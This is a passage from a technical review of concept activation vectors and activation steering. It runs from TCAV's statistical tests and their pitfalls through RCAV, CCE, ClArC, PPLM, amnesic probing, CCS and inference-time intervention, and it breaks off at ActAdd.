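The exception is a picture whose sensitivity is exactly zero, because TCAV counts it as "not positive" whichever way the CAV points. If a fifth of the zebra photographs had zero sensitivity, random CAVs would average 0.4. A concept that also averaged 0.4 would then appear significantly below 0.5, although it scored the same as random CAVs.

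The choice also determines whether the test accounts for the spread of the random CAVs' scores. If 30 runs have a mean of 0.62 and a standard deviation of 0.15, then t against a fixed 0.5 is 4.4, which easily passes at p < 0.01. If 30 random CAVs average exactly 0.5 but have a standard deviation of 0.3, Welch's test includes their spread in the standard error, so t drops to 2.0 and the concept fails.

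### A random concept can pass

Whichever null the user picks, every run uses the same concept set and class pictures, and only the random pictures change. The t-test therefore estimates how well the average score would hold up with more random pictures. It doesn't show how the score would change with fifty other photographs of stripes, or whether the direction represents stripes at all.

This leaves a gap in the protection against meaningless concepts, as a simplified case shows. Suppose the layers after the chosen one are linear, so every zebra image has the same gradient and each run scores exactly 0 or 1. (Nicolson and colleagues avoid such layers for this reason.) Suppose also that the CAV is a difference of means and the concept is fifty random photographs.

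Those fifty photographs will by chance lie slightly further along the zebra gradient than the average photograph, or slightly less far. If they lie one standard error further, they will exceed a fresh random set of fifty in 84% of runs. The mean score is then 0.84 with a standard deviation of 0.37, which gives a t of about 21 over 500 runs. The meaningless concept passes the test easily because every run uses the same fifty photographs.

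Draws like this are common. In this simplified case, about 36% of random concept sets would pass the test with ten runs and about 90% with 500, although a threshold of 0.025 should let through only 2.5%. Additional runs raise the false positive rate because they measure the same fixed set's chance deviation from 0.5 more precisely. Comparing with random CAVs doesn't fix this, since their average score is still close to 0.5 and the fixed set's average is not. Real layers are usually less extreme, so these percentages are not estimates for published results, but the fixed concept set has the same effect wherever the score is sensitive to it.

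One repair is to treat random sets the same way as the concept. The user would hold one random set fixed as a pretend concept, retrain its vector against many other random sets and record the average score. After repeating this for, say, 100 pretend concepts, the user would accept the real concept only if its average lay outside the range containing nearly all of theirs. Pfau and colleagues later built a stricter test into RCAV, their variant of the method. Another repair is to draw new concept pictures for every run, but ten runs of fifty pictures would need 500 labelled examples, and much of TCAV's appeal is that 30 can be enough.

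### Scores that do not settle

Soni, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial TCAV*, reported that TCAV's results vary significantly with the random seed, because the random pictures' activations can fall anywhere, including where they overlap with the concept's. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, worked out how much adding random examples reduces this variation. Like Kim and colleagues' test, their theory keeps the concept examples fixed and varies only the random ones.

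They proved that the variance of a CAV shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. The variance of the conceptual sensitivity for a single input shrinks at the same rate. They checked this by training 50 CAVs at each of several sizes from 10 to 300 random examples, and repeated the procedure ten times. The 1/N pattern held in every network they tested, including image classifiers, a model that predicts income from census records, text models, and models that handle both pictures and text.

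In most settings, the variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly constant as N grew, even though the CAV itself became more stable. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to "borderline points", inputs whose sensitivity is close to zero. Suppose that a photograph's sensitivity, measured with a CAV trained on N random examples, has a standard deviation of 1/√N. If the true sensitivity is 0.1, the measured value is positive in 62% of runs with 10 examples, 84% with 100 and 99.9% with 1,000. If the true sensitivity is zero, the measured value is positive half the time, however many examples there are.

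Adding more zebra photographs doesn't average out this variation. All the photographs in a run share one CAV, so when it shifts slightly, the directional derivatives for many borderline photographs can change sign together. If a fifth of the photographs went from positive to negative, the score would fall by 0.2. Wenkmann and Garreau give the example of a user who gets 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, and so reaches different conclusions about the same concept.

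They recommend averaging scores over many runs, as Kim and colleagues had. When they divided a fixed total of 2,000 random pictures among different numbers of runs, the variance of the average score fell as the number of runs rose. They therefore advise using many runs with modest random sets to get a stable TCAV score, but training a single CAV on as many random examples as possible to get a stable direction for steering a model. Because the right numbers depend on the layer, the classifier and its settings, they recommend working them out again for each new model.

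### One good CAV or many poor ones

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, argue against splitting the random examples among several CAVs. They blame the instability on counting only the sign of each sensitivity, so that 0.0001 counts as 1 and −0.0001 as 0. Averaging over runs hides the jumps but pulls the score towards 0.5. In the example above, a photograph with a true sensitivity of 0.1 counts as 1 in 99.9% of cases with one CAV trained on 1,000 random examples. With ten CAVs trained on 100 examples each, its average is only 0.84, although the total number of examples is the same.

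They replace the hard vote with a smooth one:

vote(x) = Φ(κ · S(x) ÷ τ(x))

The class score is the average of Φ(κS(x)/τ(x)) over the pictures in the class. S(x) is the conceptual sensitivity of picture x, and τ(x) is its standard deviation due to uncertainty in the CAV. Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and κ sets how steep it is. With κ = 1, a sensitivity of zero counts as 0.5, one standard deviation above zero counts as 0.84, and three count as 0.999. As κ becomes very large, the score approaches the original TCAV score.

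With κ = 1, each vote is the probability that the picture's true sensitivity is positive, given the data and no prior preference for either sign. Schnoor and colleagues also give a smaller κ that reproduces the multi-run method's average from one CAV, and they prove that the resulting score's variance is no larger than that of the multi-run score. Both results assume that the sensitivity varies normally around its true value and that the user knows its standard deviation, which in practice must be estimated.

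Their approach partly closes the gap in the t-test because it also treats the concept pictures as a random sample. The lucky set of fifty random photographs would typically score about 0.76 with κ = 1, which is weak evidence of a positive effect, whereas the t-test gave 21. The approach accounts only for chance in which concept pictures are drawn. If a user's striped photographs all come from safari trips, it still treats safari scenes as part of the concept "striped".

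Wenkmann and Garreau's advice to average many runs still makes sense for anyone who keeps the original sign count. For users willing to change the score, the argument for one well-estimated CAV looks stronger, since such a CAV uses all the data and gives a direct measure of its uncertainty.

### Stable scores for the wrong concept

Nicolson and colleagues studied what a CAV represents when it is perfectly stable. They created Elements, a synthetic image dataset in which each image contains four objects with controlled shapes, colours and textures. Because they defined the classes, they knew which concepts an accurate network had to use.

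In one version, colours and shapes were unrelated. For the class "striped triangles", only the CAVs for stripes and triangles had high scores across several layers. In another version, triangles were the only shape that could be red. The score for "red" was then also high, although being red doesn't make an object a striped triangle. The network made no mistakes on the 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, so it probably didn't rely on red. More likely, the score was high because the CAVs for red and triangle pointed in similar directions.

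Repeating the test with new random pictures can't reveal this problem, because the overlap is present in every run. Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing the cosine similarity between the CAVs of related concepts, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In a third version, where red and triangle always appeared together, their CAVs were nearly as similar as repeated CAVs for the same concept. CAVs for colours that could not appear on the same object tended to have negative similarity, so a CAV for "red" also meant "not blue" and "not green".

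A concept's effect can also depend on the layer. In Elements, the concept "cross" influenced one class positively at one layer and negatively at the next, even though the classifiers recognised the shapes with over 93% accuracy at both. In a ResNet-50, stripes seemed to matter for tigers and leopards at a late layer but not at earlier ones. Nicolson and colleagues compared the significant scores for the same concept and class across layers. The scores usually agreed well on the direction of the effect, but in 23% of cases in Elements and 14% in the ResNet-50, at least a quarter of the layers showed the opposite effect to the rest.

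They also proved that two CAVs at different layers can have the same effect only if the network between them computes a linear function, possibly plus a function that repeats with the CAV as its period. Ordinary networks are unlikely to satisfy this condition. When layers disagree, neither score is necessarily wrong, because the CAVs may capture different aspects of the concept, but a score from one layer then can't support a general claim about the model. They recommend testing several layers.

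A CAV can also depend on where the concept appears in the concept pictures. When they all showed stripes on the left, the CAV represented "stripes on the left". For a class defined as striped triangles on the left, the CAVs for stripes on the left and triangles on the left had high scores, while the scores of the CAVs for stripes and triangles on the right often did not differ significantly from those of random CAVs.

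Their most useful example for judging the t-test is a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, from photographs. They tested medical concepts such as irregular streaks, using 70 pictures per concept and 30 random sets. Many of these concepts had scores that agreed across layers, and the irregular signs scored high for malignant lesions, as a doctor would expect. But the classifiers behind the CAVs were only 50–65% accurate, when guessing would give 50%.

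Replacing the random negative pictures with pictures that lacked the sign raised the accuracy to 60–75%, but it also made the CAVs for opposite signs similar. The CAV for regular blood vessels had a positive similarity only with the CAV for irregular ones, probably because both had been trained against the same negative pictures. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could give meaningful scores, however consistent they looked. Checking the classifier's accuracy on held-out pictures takes almost no extra work, and here it would have been a better warning than the t-test.

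### Tampering with the concept pictures

Brown and Kvinge showed that an attacker could change a TCAV result by altering the concept pictures. Their "token pushing" attack changes each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, over 20 steps. Each step moves the picture's activation closer to a chosen point, such as the average activation of unrelated photographs or of pictures that show another concept. The altered pictures look much like the originals, but the classifier learns a different CAV from them.

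With 40 striped pictures and 70 random sets, an attacker could make stripes look much less important for zebras. Altering corgi pictures so that their activations moved towards those of honeycomb textures made "corgi" look important to the class "honeycomb". The attacker does not need access to the network being tested, since pictures altered for one image classifier also lowered the apparent importance of stripes in two others with different designs, at nearly every layer tested.

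Brown and Kvinge plotted 95% confidence intervals over the 70 random sets to check that the effect did not depend on a particular choice of random pictures. The attack worked despite the retraining, as expected, because every run used the same altered concept pictures. A user who saw only the attacked results could take their consistency as a sign of reliability.

Deliberate tampering is probably rare, but adding random noise to the concept pictures also changed the scores. The problem therefore also affects concept pictures that differ from the network's training data simply because, for example, they were taken with a different camera. Brown and Kvinge recommend guarding the concept set as carefully as the model, since many analyses may use the same small collection. Repeating the analysis with a second, independently collected set would be a simple check.

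### Testing by betting

Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, test a different null hypothesis, that the network's output is statistically independent of the amount of the concept in a picture. They measure that amount by projecting the picture's activation onto the concept vector. The vector can be a CAV, or it can come from a model trained on pictures and captions together, which turns the word "stripes" into a vector without example pictures.

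Their test works like a series of bets against independence. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes part of it on each round. Wealth changes according to

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + stake × payoff)

where stake and payoff both lie between −1 and 1. If the output and the concept really are independent, the payoffs average zero and the bettor has no way to profit in the long run. The test rejects independence once wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the false-positive rate the user will accept. For α = 0.05, the target is 20. If each round has a stake of 0.5 and a payoff of 0.5, wealth grows by a quarter each time and passes 20 after 14 rounds.

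The user can stop as soon as the evidence is sufficient, and the chance of wrongly rejecting independence stays at or below α. The number of rounds also ranks the concepts, because those with stronger effects reach the target sooner. Teneggi and Sulam add a procedure that controls false discoveries when many concepts are tested at once, whereas Kim and colleagues had corrected for multiple tests with m = 2.

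However, a class score can depend statistically on a concept even when its sensitivity to that concept is zero. Suppose a layer has two activations that are always equal, the class score is the first one, and the concept vector picks out the second. The gradient (1, 0) and the concept vector (0, 1) are at right angles, so the conceptual sensitivity is zero for every picture. Yet the score and the amount of the concept always rise and fall together, so the concept would count as important under the betting test. TCAV measures how the score would change if only the concept changed, which is closer to what a user means by asking whether the network *uses* the concept.

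To deal with such associations, Teneggi and Sulam offer a version of the test that holds other concepts constant. For example, a "dog" score may depend on "stick" when "stick" is tested alone, but not once the test accounts for "tail" and "paws". Another version applies to a single picture. To hold concepts constant, the user must choose the right ones to include and estimate how each varies when the others are fixed. Teneggi and Sulam do this for around 20 concepts, a number they consider manageable.

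Their guarantee of a false-positive rate of at most 5% applies to the vector the user supplies. If a "red" vector mostly represents triangles, the test can correctly detect that the output depends on the vector, and the user will still draw the wrong conclusion about red.

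## Moving activations along concept directions, 2019–2022

In the draft of their paper, Kim and colleagues suggested adding a multiple of a CAV to a layer's activations to adjust a network's results. Between 2019 and 2022, several groups moved activations along learned directions in this way to measure a concept's effect, explain a mistake, remove an unwanted cue, or change what a language model writes. The groups working on image classifiers explicitly built on TCAV, but the best-known method for text had a different origin.

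### A finite push with a stricter test

Pfau and colleagues kept the CAV but replaced both the derivative and the t-test. Their method, RCAV (robust concept activation vectors), trains a classifier to separate pictures of one concept from pictures of related ones, such as red from green, blue and yellow. The sensitivity of a picture is the effect of a finite push along this CAV, as in their contrast experiment:

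s(x) = p(f(x) + αv) − p(f(x))

Here f(x) is the activation, v is the CAV scaled to length one, and p is the rest of the network up to the probability of the class. The step size α was 10 in the main experiments. The class score S is the share of the class's pictures for which s(x) is at least 0, minus 0.5, so a score of 0 means the concept has no consistent effect.

They test the score as follows:

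1. Shuffle the concept labels among the pictures, so that the "red" pictures are a random mixture of colours, and train a new CAV on them.
2. Compute the class score with this meaningless CAV.
3. Repeat this 500 times to get a null distribution.
4. Take as the p-value the share of the shuffled scores that are at least as far from 0 as the real one, and correct it for the number of tests.

Suppose the real score is 0.3, meaning that the push raises the class probability for 80% of the pictures. If 40 of the 500 shuffled CAVs score at least 0.3 or at most −0.3, the p-value is 0.08 and the concept fails. Under TCAV's t-test, a set of random pictures that happens to get an extreme score can pass because every run reuses that set. In the shuffle test, each shuffled CAV's score varies by chance separately, which widens the null distribution, and adding more shuffles doesn't make it easier for a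 meaningless concept to pass.

To count false positives, Pfau and colleagues tested textures on great white sharks and colours on aprons, two ImageNet classes that seemed unrelated to those concepts. TCAV's test gave a false positive every time. RCAV's test gave false positives in 13% of cases for sharks and 5% for aprons before the correction, and none after it. These percentages would correspond to two false positives out of 15 and one out of 20 if the tests covered three textures and four colours at five layers each.

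They also combined each way of scoring with each test, using the sharks and uncorrected p-values:

| Comparison used in the test | False positives, RCAV's score | False positives, TCAV's score |
|---|---|---|
| CAVs from shuffled labels | 13% | 60% |
| Random vectors | 40% | 80% |
| t-test | 93% | 100% |

The choice of test affects the false positive rate more than the choice of score. Switching to RCAV's score while keeping the t-test cuts false positives from 100% to 93%, and replacing the t-test as well cuts them to 13%. Random vectors are a weaker comparison than shuffled labels, probably because most random directions have little to do with how the pictures differ, so moving activations along them has less consistent effects.

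These rates are based on the assumption that the network ignores texture when it recognises sharks, which nobody has checked. The test also doesn't show whether a CAV represents the right concept. In the Elements dataset, a "red" CAV that mostly represented triangles would probably outperform the shuffled CAVs easily.

RCAV did less well on pictures of clothing that Pfau and colleagues covered in patterns such as spirals and zigzags. It put 64% of image pairs in the right order of sensitivity, compared with 53% for TCAV and 50% for guessing. At most layers, changing the pattern moved the activations of different pictures in different directions, so no single vector could represent the change, and any method that adds one fixed direction has the same limit.

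### Pushing until a mistake is corrected

In *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (2021), Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou started from a wrong prediction and searched for the concepts that would correct it, whereas RCAV starts from a concept and measures its effect. For example, if a network mistakes a zebra for an African hunting dog, adding "stripes" and removing "polka dots" might correct the prediction.

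Their method, CCE, first learns a CAV for each concept in a large collection, in the same way as Kim and colleagues. It then looks for the weights w₁, w₂ and so on that minimise

error of h(f(x) + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …) on the correct label + 0.1 × (sum of the weights' sizes) + 0.01 × (length of the weight vector)

Here h is the rest of the network and each c is a CAV, scaled so that a weight of 1 adds the largest amount of the concept seen in the examples. The penalty on the sum sets most weights to zero or close to it, which keeps the explanation short. Limits on the weights prevent the search from adding a concept the picture already shows, removing one it lacks, or adding more than the largest amount seen in the examples.

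Abid and colleagues tested this on networks with known faults. They trained 20 networks to recognise five kinds of animal, and in each one they paired one animal with a particular object or setting, so that all the dogs might be in snow. That network recognised 76% of dogs in snow and 12% of dogs elsewhere. They then ran CCE on 50 misclassified pictures per network and checked whether the paired concept was among the three with the highest weights:

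| Method | Paired concept in the top three |
|---|---|
| CCE | 95% |
| Each concept pushed separately | 91% |
| CCE on a network trained without the pairing | 4% |
| Three concepts picked at random | 2% |
| TCAV's conceptual sensitivity | 0.3% |

The third row is the most informative control because it uses the same method and pictures on a network that never learned the pairing. The 95% therefore reflects what the faulty networks had learned rather than an artifact of the method.

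Conceptual sensitivity did worse than guessing, but Abid and colleagues note that it was not meant to explain single pictures. Part of the gap is probably also due to scale. Sensitivity measures the effect per unit of length along a CAV, while pushing along each concept separately adds the largest realistic amount of that concept. Sensitivity can therefore be high along a direction in which pictures hardly vary, even if that direction cannot explain a mistake.

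They checked the CAVs only by their accuracy on held-out pictures. They kept 168 of the 170 concepts and dropped those below 70%, a cutoff that the medical CAVs Nicolson and colleagues trained against random pictures would have failed. But they didn't add meaningless CAVs to the collection to see how often those would get large weights. In a test on photographs of skin disease, "water" and "ashcan" sometimes appeared among the explanations, which they attributed to overlap with relevant textures.

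CCE also gave useful results on real medical models. One network had learned to detect collapsed lungs using only chest X-rays taken from the front. For all 150 side-view X-rays that it misclassified, CCE gave "lateral view" the most negative weight, meaning that removing this concept would help most to correct the prediction.

### Removing an unwanted clue

A neural network can get the right answer from the wrong clue, such as a watermark that appears only on photographs of one class. Researchers name such networks after Clever Hans, a Berlin horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2019) presents a way to find these clues and two ways to remove them, called Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC). The paper cites Kim and colleagues' CAVs as the motivation for both removal methods.

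The simpler version, P-ClArC, leaves the network's weights alone. It trains a CAV, v, to separate pictures with the clue from pictures without it, and inserts one extra step after the chosen layer:

new activation = a − (v·a)v + (v·z)v

Here a is the activation and z is the average activation of the pictures without the clue. The first two terms erase the direction, as in the smile example, and the last sets the score to that of z instead of zero. With the smile direction v = (0.6, 0.8), the smiling average (5, 5) scores 7 and the unsmiling average scores 2. The step turns (5, 5) into (5, 5) − 7v + 2v = (2, 1), which is the unsmiling average.

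The other version, A-ClArC, adds the clue to pictures of every class and continues training, so that the clue no longer helps the network tell the classes apart. Anders and colleagues freeze the layers up to the chosen one during this training. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), the network could otherwise learn to represent the clue along a different direction, which would undo the correction.

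Their medical example is a network that classifies skin lesions. Some training photographs showed colourful band-aids next to the skin, but only in the class of harmless moles, so the network might learn to treat a band-aid as a sign that a lesion is harmless. Adding the band-aid CAV at a middle layer cut the average probability of the correct class from 0.97 to 0.30 and raised that of "harmless mole" from 0.51 to 0.94. With P-ClArC, they were 0.96 and 0.52.

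The first half of this result shows that the direction strongly affects the diagnosis. The recovery is much weaker evidence, because the step resets the score along v no matter how much of v was added, and so would cancel the addition of almost any vector. At the input layer, Anders and colleagues did not consider the CAV meaningful, yet the step still raised the probability of the correct class from 0.38 to 0.83. They recognised this problem and also examined heatmaps of real photographs. At a later layer, the heatmaps showed the network relying less on the band-aids and more on the moles.

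They also ran a control with random directions. In a set of handwritten digits, they coloured 20% of the examples of one digit, so that colour became a clue to that digit. When they then coloured the test digits too, P-ClArC did better than the uncorrected network with the learned CAV, but considerably worse with random vectors. This is good evidence that the learned direction matters. Erasing one random direction out of many should change little, though, so the size of the damage is surprising. The random vectors may have differed from the learned ones in length or in some other way besides direction.

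A CAV can also pick up features that tend to occur with the one it is meant to capture. When Anders and colleagues tried to stop a network from using shirt collars to decide whether a face was male, the CAV also responded to uncovered ears. Applying P-ClArC raised the average probability of "female" to 0.60, above its original value of 0.49.

### Steering a language model with a classifier

The methods described so far change how a network labels a picture. In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) changed what a language model writes without retraining it. They used the 345-million-weight version of OpenAI's GPT-2.

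When a model of this type predicts the next piece of text, each layer looks back at numbers it has stored for the earlier pieces, called keys and values. Dathathri and colleagues alter this stored history, H, before each new piece:

1. Run the model on the text so far and use a small "attribute model" to estimate the probability p(a | H) that the text has the wanted attribute a, such as a positive tone.
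2. Compute the gradient of log p(a | H), which is the direction in which changing the history raises this probability fastest.
3. Move the history a small distance in that direction, and repeat the first two steps with the altered history, 3 to 10 times in all.
4. Run the model with the altered history and draw the next piece of text.

If ΔH is the total change so far and g is the gradient of log p(a | H + ΔH), each update is

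ΔH ← ΔH + α · g ÷ ‖g‖^γ

where ‖g‖ is the gradient's length, α is the step size and γ controls how far the update ignores that length. Left unchecked, the pushes soon lead to unnatural text. Dathathri and colleagues therefore add a term that keeps the predictions close to those of the unaltered model, and they mix the two models' predictions before drawing each piece.

"Plug and Play Language Models" (2019) tests two kinds of attribute model. One is a list of words on a topic, such as religion, and needs no training. The other is a linear probe trained on the model's activations. The method pushes the model's history, the cached keys and values from earlier tokens, along the attribute model's gradient. The direction of the push therefore depends on the text and changes at every step, whereas a steering vector is computed once and reused. If the push went into the layer that the probe reads,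 and the probe had two classes, the gradient would always point along the probe's weight vector, as a CAV does.

People rated the output of four versions of the model, with fluency on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Version | On topic | Fluency | Right sentiment | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged GPT-2 | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Best of several samples | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Push | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
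| Push and best of several samples | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

The topic results come from word lists and the sentiment results from the trained classifier. For topics, most of the improvement came from pushing the activations. For sentiment, pushing the activations roughly doubled the success rate, but so did generating several samples and keeping the one the classifier scored highest. The push also made the text considerably less fluent. Combining the two methods worked far better than either alone. The evidence for the push is therefore weaker in the classifier version, which most resembles a CAV.

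Dathathri and colleagues also moved activations in the direction that lowered the score from a classifier of toxic language. With prompts designed to provoke racist text, the share of toxic outputs fell from 63.6% to 4.6%. With ordinary prompts that named one of three ethnic or religious groups, it fell for two groups, from 10% to 6% and from 12% to 4%, but rose from 8% to 10% for the third.

None of the four versions in the table pushes the history in a random direction. A random push is very unlikely to make GPT-2 write about religion, so the topic result probably doesn't need that control. The control would be more useful for fluency, since it would separate the loss of fluency caused by steering toward the attribute from the loss caused by any disturbance to the history.

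Plug and Play Language Models does not cite Kim and colleagues. Its approach comes from Plug & Play Generative Networks, a 2017 method that steers an image generator with a separate classifier.

### Erasing a property from text representations

Bolukbasi and colleagues had erased one gender direction from word vectors. *Null It Out* (2020) describes a way to remove a property such as gender more thoroughly, called iterative nullspace projection. A linear classifier learns to predict the property from the vectors, and the method erases the classifier's direction, w, scaled to length one:

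x → x − (w·x)w

A second classifier then learns to predict the property from what is left, and the method erases its direction too. This repeats until new classifiers do little better than chance. The method combines all the erasures into a single matrix, P.

Erasing one direction is often not enough to remove a concept, because the classifier that found the direction may not use all the information about the concept. Suppose the vectors for women's names average (2, 1), those for men's names average (0, 0), and the classifier uses only the first number. Erasing its direction, (1, 0), leaves averages of (0, 1) and (0, 0), so a second classifier can still tell the groups apart using the second number.

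Erasing the difference of means, (2, 1), would make the averages identical in one step. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that this single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method, and changed the words' nearest neighbours less. The iterative method scored better on WEAT, a test of biased associations between words. But the paper reports that most of the iterative method's effects appeared after linear classifiers could no longer recover gender, so they are unlikely to come from removing subtler traces of bias.

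Unlike a probe, erasure can also show whether a model *uses* a property. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed a property from the representations of BERT, a language model from Google that fills in missing words, and measured how its behaviour changed:

effect of the property = performance with h − performance with Ph

where h is the original representation and Ph is the same representation after the erasure. One of their questions was whether BERT needs to know a word's part of speech to predict words. Across their analyses, how well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the model's task depended on it. A property that is easy to read may therefore be one that the model hardly uses.

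TCAV addresses the same question with a derivative, and its results can disagree with those of erasure. Suppose a later unit adds 1 to a word's score whenever the activation's value along the "noun" direction is above 3, and that value is 7. A tiny change along the direction leaves the word's score the same, so the conceptual sensitivity is zero, but erasing the direction sets the value to 0 and removes the extra 1. Erasing many directions can damage a model whatever they represent, so a fall in performance is evidence about the property only if it is larger than the fall from erasing the same number of random directions.

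The papers introducing two of the best-known language-model methods of 2023 cite this work on text. The ActAdd paper, which steers a model by adding the difference between its activations for two prompts, describes Plug and Play Language Models as an early antecedent. The representation engineering (RepE) paper, which uses directions both to detect concepts and to control output, cites Elazar and colleagues. Dathathri and colleagues, who developed Plug and Play Language Models, had taken the idea of pushing a model's activations from image generation, so the idea reached the 2023 work by at least one route that did not go through TCAV.

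## Reading vectors and steering vectors in language models, 2022–2023

Dathathri and colleagues computed a new change to GPT-2's activations for each piece of text it generated. Most of the methods that followed in 2022 and 2023 compute a direction once and reuse it for every input, as TCAV does with a CAV. They differ in the examples they need, how they calculate the direction, and where in the text they read or add it.

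A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each layer has a separate activation for every token. The residual stream is the activation passed from layer to layer, and each layer adds its output to it. Below, f(x) is the residual stream at a chosen layer, at the last token of the text x unless another position is given. As before, v is the direction and α is the strength of the push. Reading computes f(x) · v, and steering replaces f(x) with f(x) + αv.

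### A vector for every sentence

Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, asked whether adding one vector to GPT-2's activations could make it write any sentence they chose. They used a version with 117 million weights and 768 numbers per activation. For a target sentence with tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, they looked for the vector z that maximises

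log p(x₁ | z) + log p(x₂ | x₁, z) + log p(x₃ | x₁, x₂, z) + …

In "Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models" (2022), Subramani, Suresh and Peters looked for a vector z that would make a language model produce a chosen sentence. They started from a random z and adjusted it by gradient descent, leaving the model's weights unchanged. To recover the sentence, they gave the model a start-of-text token and added z to its hidden states as it generated text.

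Adding z at layer 6 or 7 of 12, and only at the first token, reproduced the target sentence almost perfectly. The output scored above 99 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with the target. The score was 34 when z was added to the word embeddings and 7 when it was added just before the output. The starting point made little difference. For 63 of 64 sentences from books, all eight random starting points led to vectors that reproduced the sentence.

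A vector of this kind stands for a whole sentence, so it is not yet a concept direction. To get one, Subramani and colleagues extracted vectors for 100 positive and 100 negative sentences from Yelp reviews and took the difference of means. They then changed a sentence's sentiment with

new z = old z + λ × (average z of the target sentiment − average z of the source sentiment)

With λ = 2, "the taste is excellent!" became "the taste is unpleasant." With λ = 1.5, the model kept repeating the word "bitter". Overall, the method did about as well as models that were built for the task and work by compressing and regenerating sentences, but worse than methods adapted from machine translation.

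The procedure closely resembles the one Larsen and colleagues used on faces, but it uses gradient descent instead of an encoder. Like theirs, it can only edit something that already exists. Each sentence needs its own optimisation before it can be changed, so the method can rewrite a review but cannot steer a reply the model has not yet written.

### Reading truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, were interested only in reading. They wanted to know which answer to a yes-or-no question a model represents as true, even if it writes the other one, and they wanted to find out without using any correct answers. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), works as follows:

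1. Write out each question twice, once answered "Yes" (x⁺) and once answered "No" (x⁻). One of the two statements is true and the other false.
2. Record f(x⁺) and f(x⁻). From every "Yes" activation subtract the average "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". Otherwise the most obvious difference between the two groups would be the word at the end.
3. Train a linear probe that turns an activation into p(x), the probability that the statement x is true. Training minimises the average over all questions of

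 [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + [the smaller of p(x⁺) and p(x⁻)]²

The first term penalizes the probe when the two probabilities don't add up to 1. The second keeps it from avoiding that penalty by answering 0.5 every time. If the probe gives 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No", the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The loss is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 if both answers are 0.5, and 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45 if both are 0.9. To answer a question, CCS averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). With 0.9 and 0.2, the average is 0.85, so the answer is "Yes".

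The loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored the answers both ways and kept the higher accuracy. This meant that no result could fall below 50%.

CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average across ten datasets and five models. This average leaves out a sixth model, whose training data overlapped with the tests. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, after an adjustment for any general preference for one answer, and a probe trained with the correct labels reached 83.7%. CCS therefore closed only about a quarter of the gap between the models' answers and the trained probe. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, only one model was seriously misled. The accuracy of its own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%.

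Burns and colleagues also tried a simpler method, in which they took the normalised difference between the two activations in each pair and found the first principal component of these differences, the axis along which they vary most. Classifying each pair by the sign of its difference's projection onto this axis was 70.1% accurate, nearly as good as the trained probe.

The weak point of CCS is its assumption that the property it finds will be truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that once CCS has removed the difference between "Yes" and "No", the next most prominent feature need not be knowledge. If every question mentioned what some character believes, for example, exactly one of the two answers would agree with the character, so "the character agrees" would satisfy both terms of the loss as well as "this is true" does.

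### Probes that choose where to push

CCS doesn't change the model's output, so it cannot show whether the direction affects what the model writes. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) used reading to decide where to steer. It worked with attention heads, the parts of a layer that each collect information from earlier tokens and add a vector to the residual stream. The data came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, with several true and false answers to each.

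Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) has three steps:

1. Run all 5,918 question-and-answer pairs through the model and record every head's output at the last token. Train one linear probe per head to tell true answers from false ones.
2. Keep the 48 heads whose probes are most accurate on held-out pairs.
3. While the model writes, change the output of each of these heads at every new token:

 new output = old output + α × σ × v

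Here v is the direction from the head's average output on false answers to its average on true ones. Li and colleagues chose it over the probe's own weights after comparing several directions. σ is the standard deviation of the head's output along v, and they set α to 15. The head's output therefore moves by ασ along v, which is 3 when σ is 0.2.

Selecting heads made sense because many probes did no better than guessing, while the best, in the 14th layer, was right 83.3% of the time. Pushing only the selected heads also worked better than pushing all of them. Each head's push never changes, so it can be added to the model's existing constants, and steering then takes almost no extra computation.

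ITI raised the score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%. The score is the share of answers that are true multiplied by the share that are informative. Informativeness matters because a model could be perfectly truthful by replying "I have no comment" to every question, and strong interventions did move the model towards that reply.

The gain was smaller in a comparison that gave each method only 5% of the TruthfulQA questions. ITI raised plain LLaMA from 30.5% to 43.5%, putting a few correctly answered questions in the prompt raised it to 49.5%, and using both raised it to 51.4%. The same ITI vectors also improved multiple-choice accuracy on three other sets of questions by 1.5 to 4.7 points.

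### One pair of prompts

ITI needs labelled answers, though a few dozen questions are enough. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, reduced the data to two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Their method, Activation Addition (ActAdd), computes

v = f(p₊) − f(p₋)

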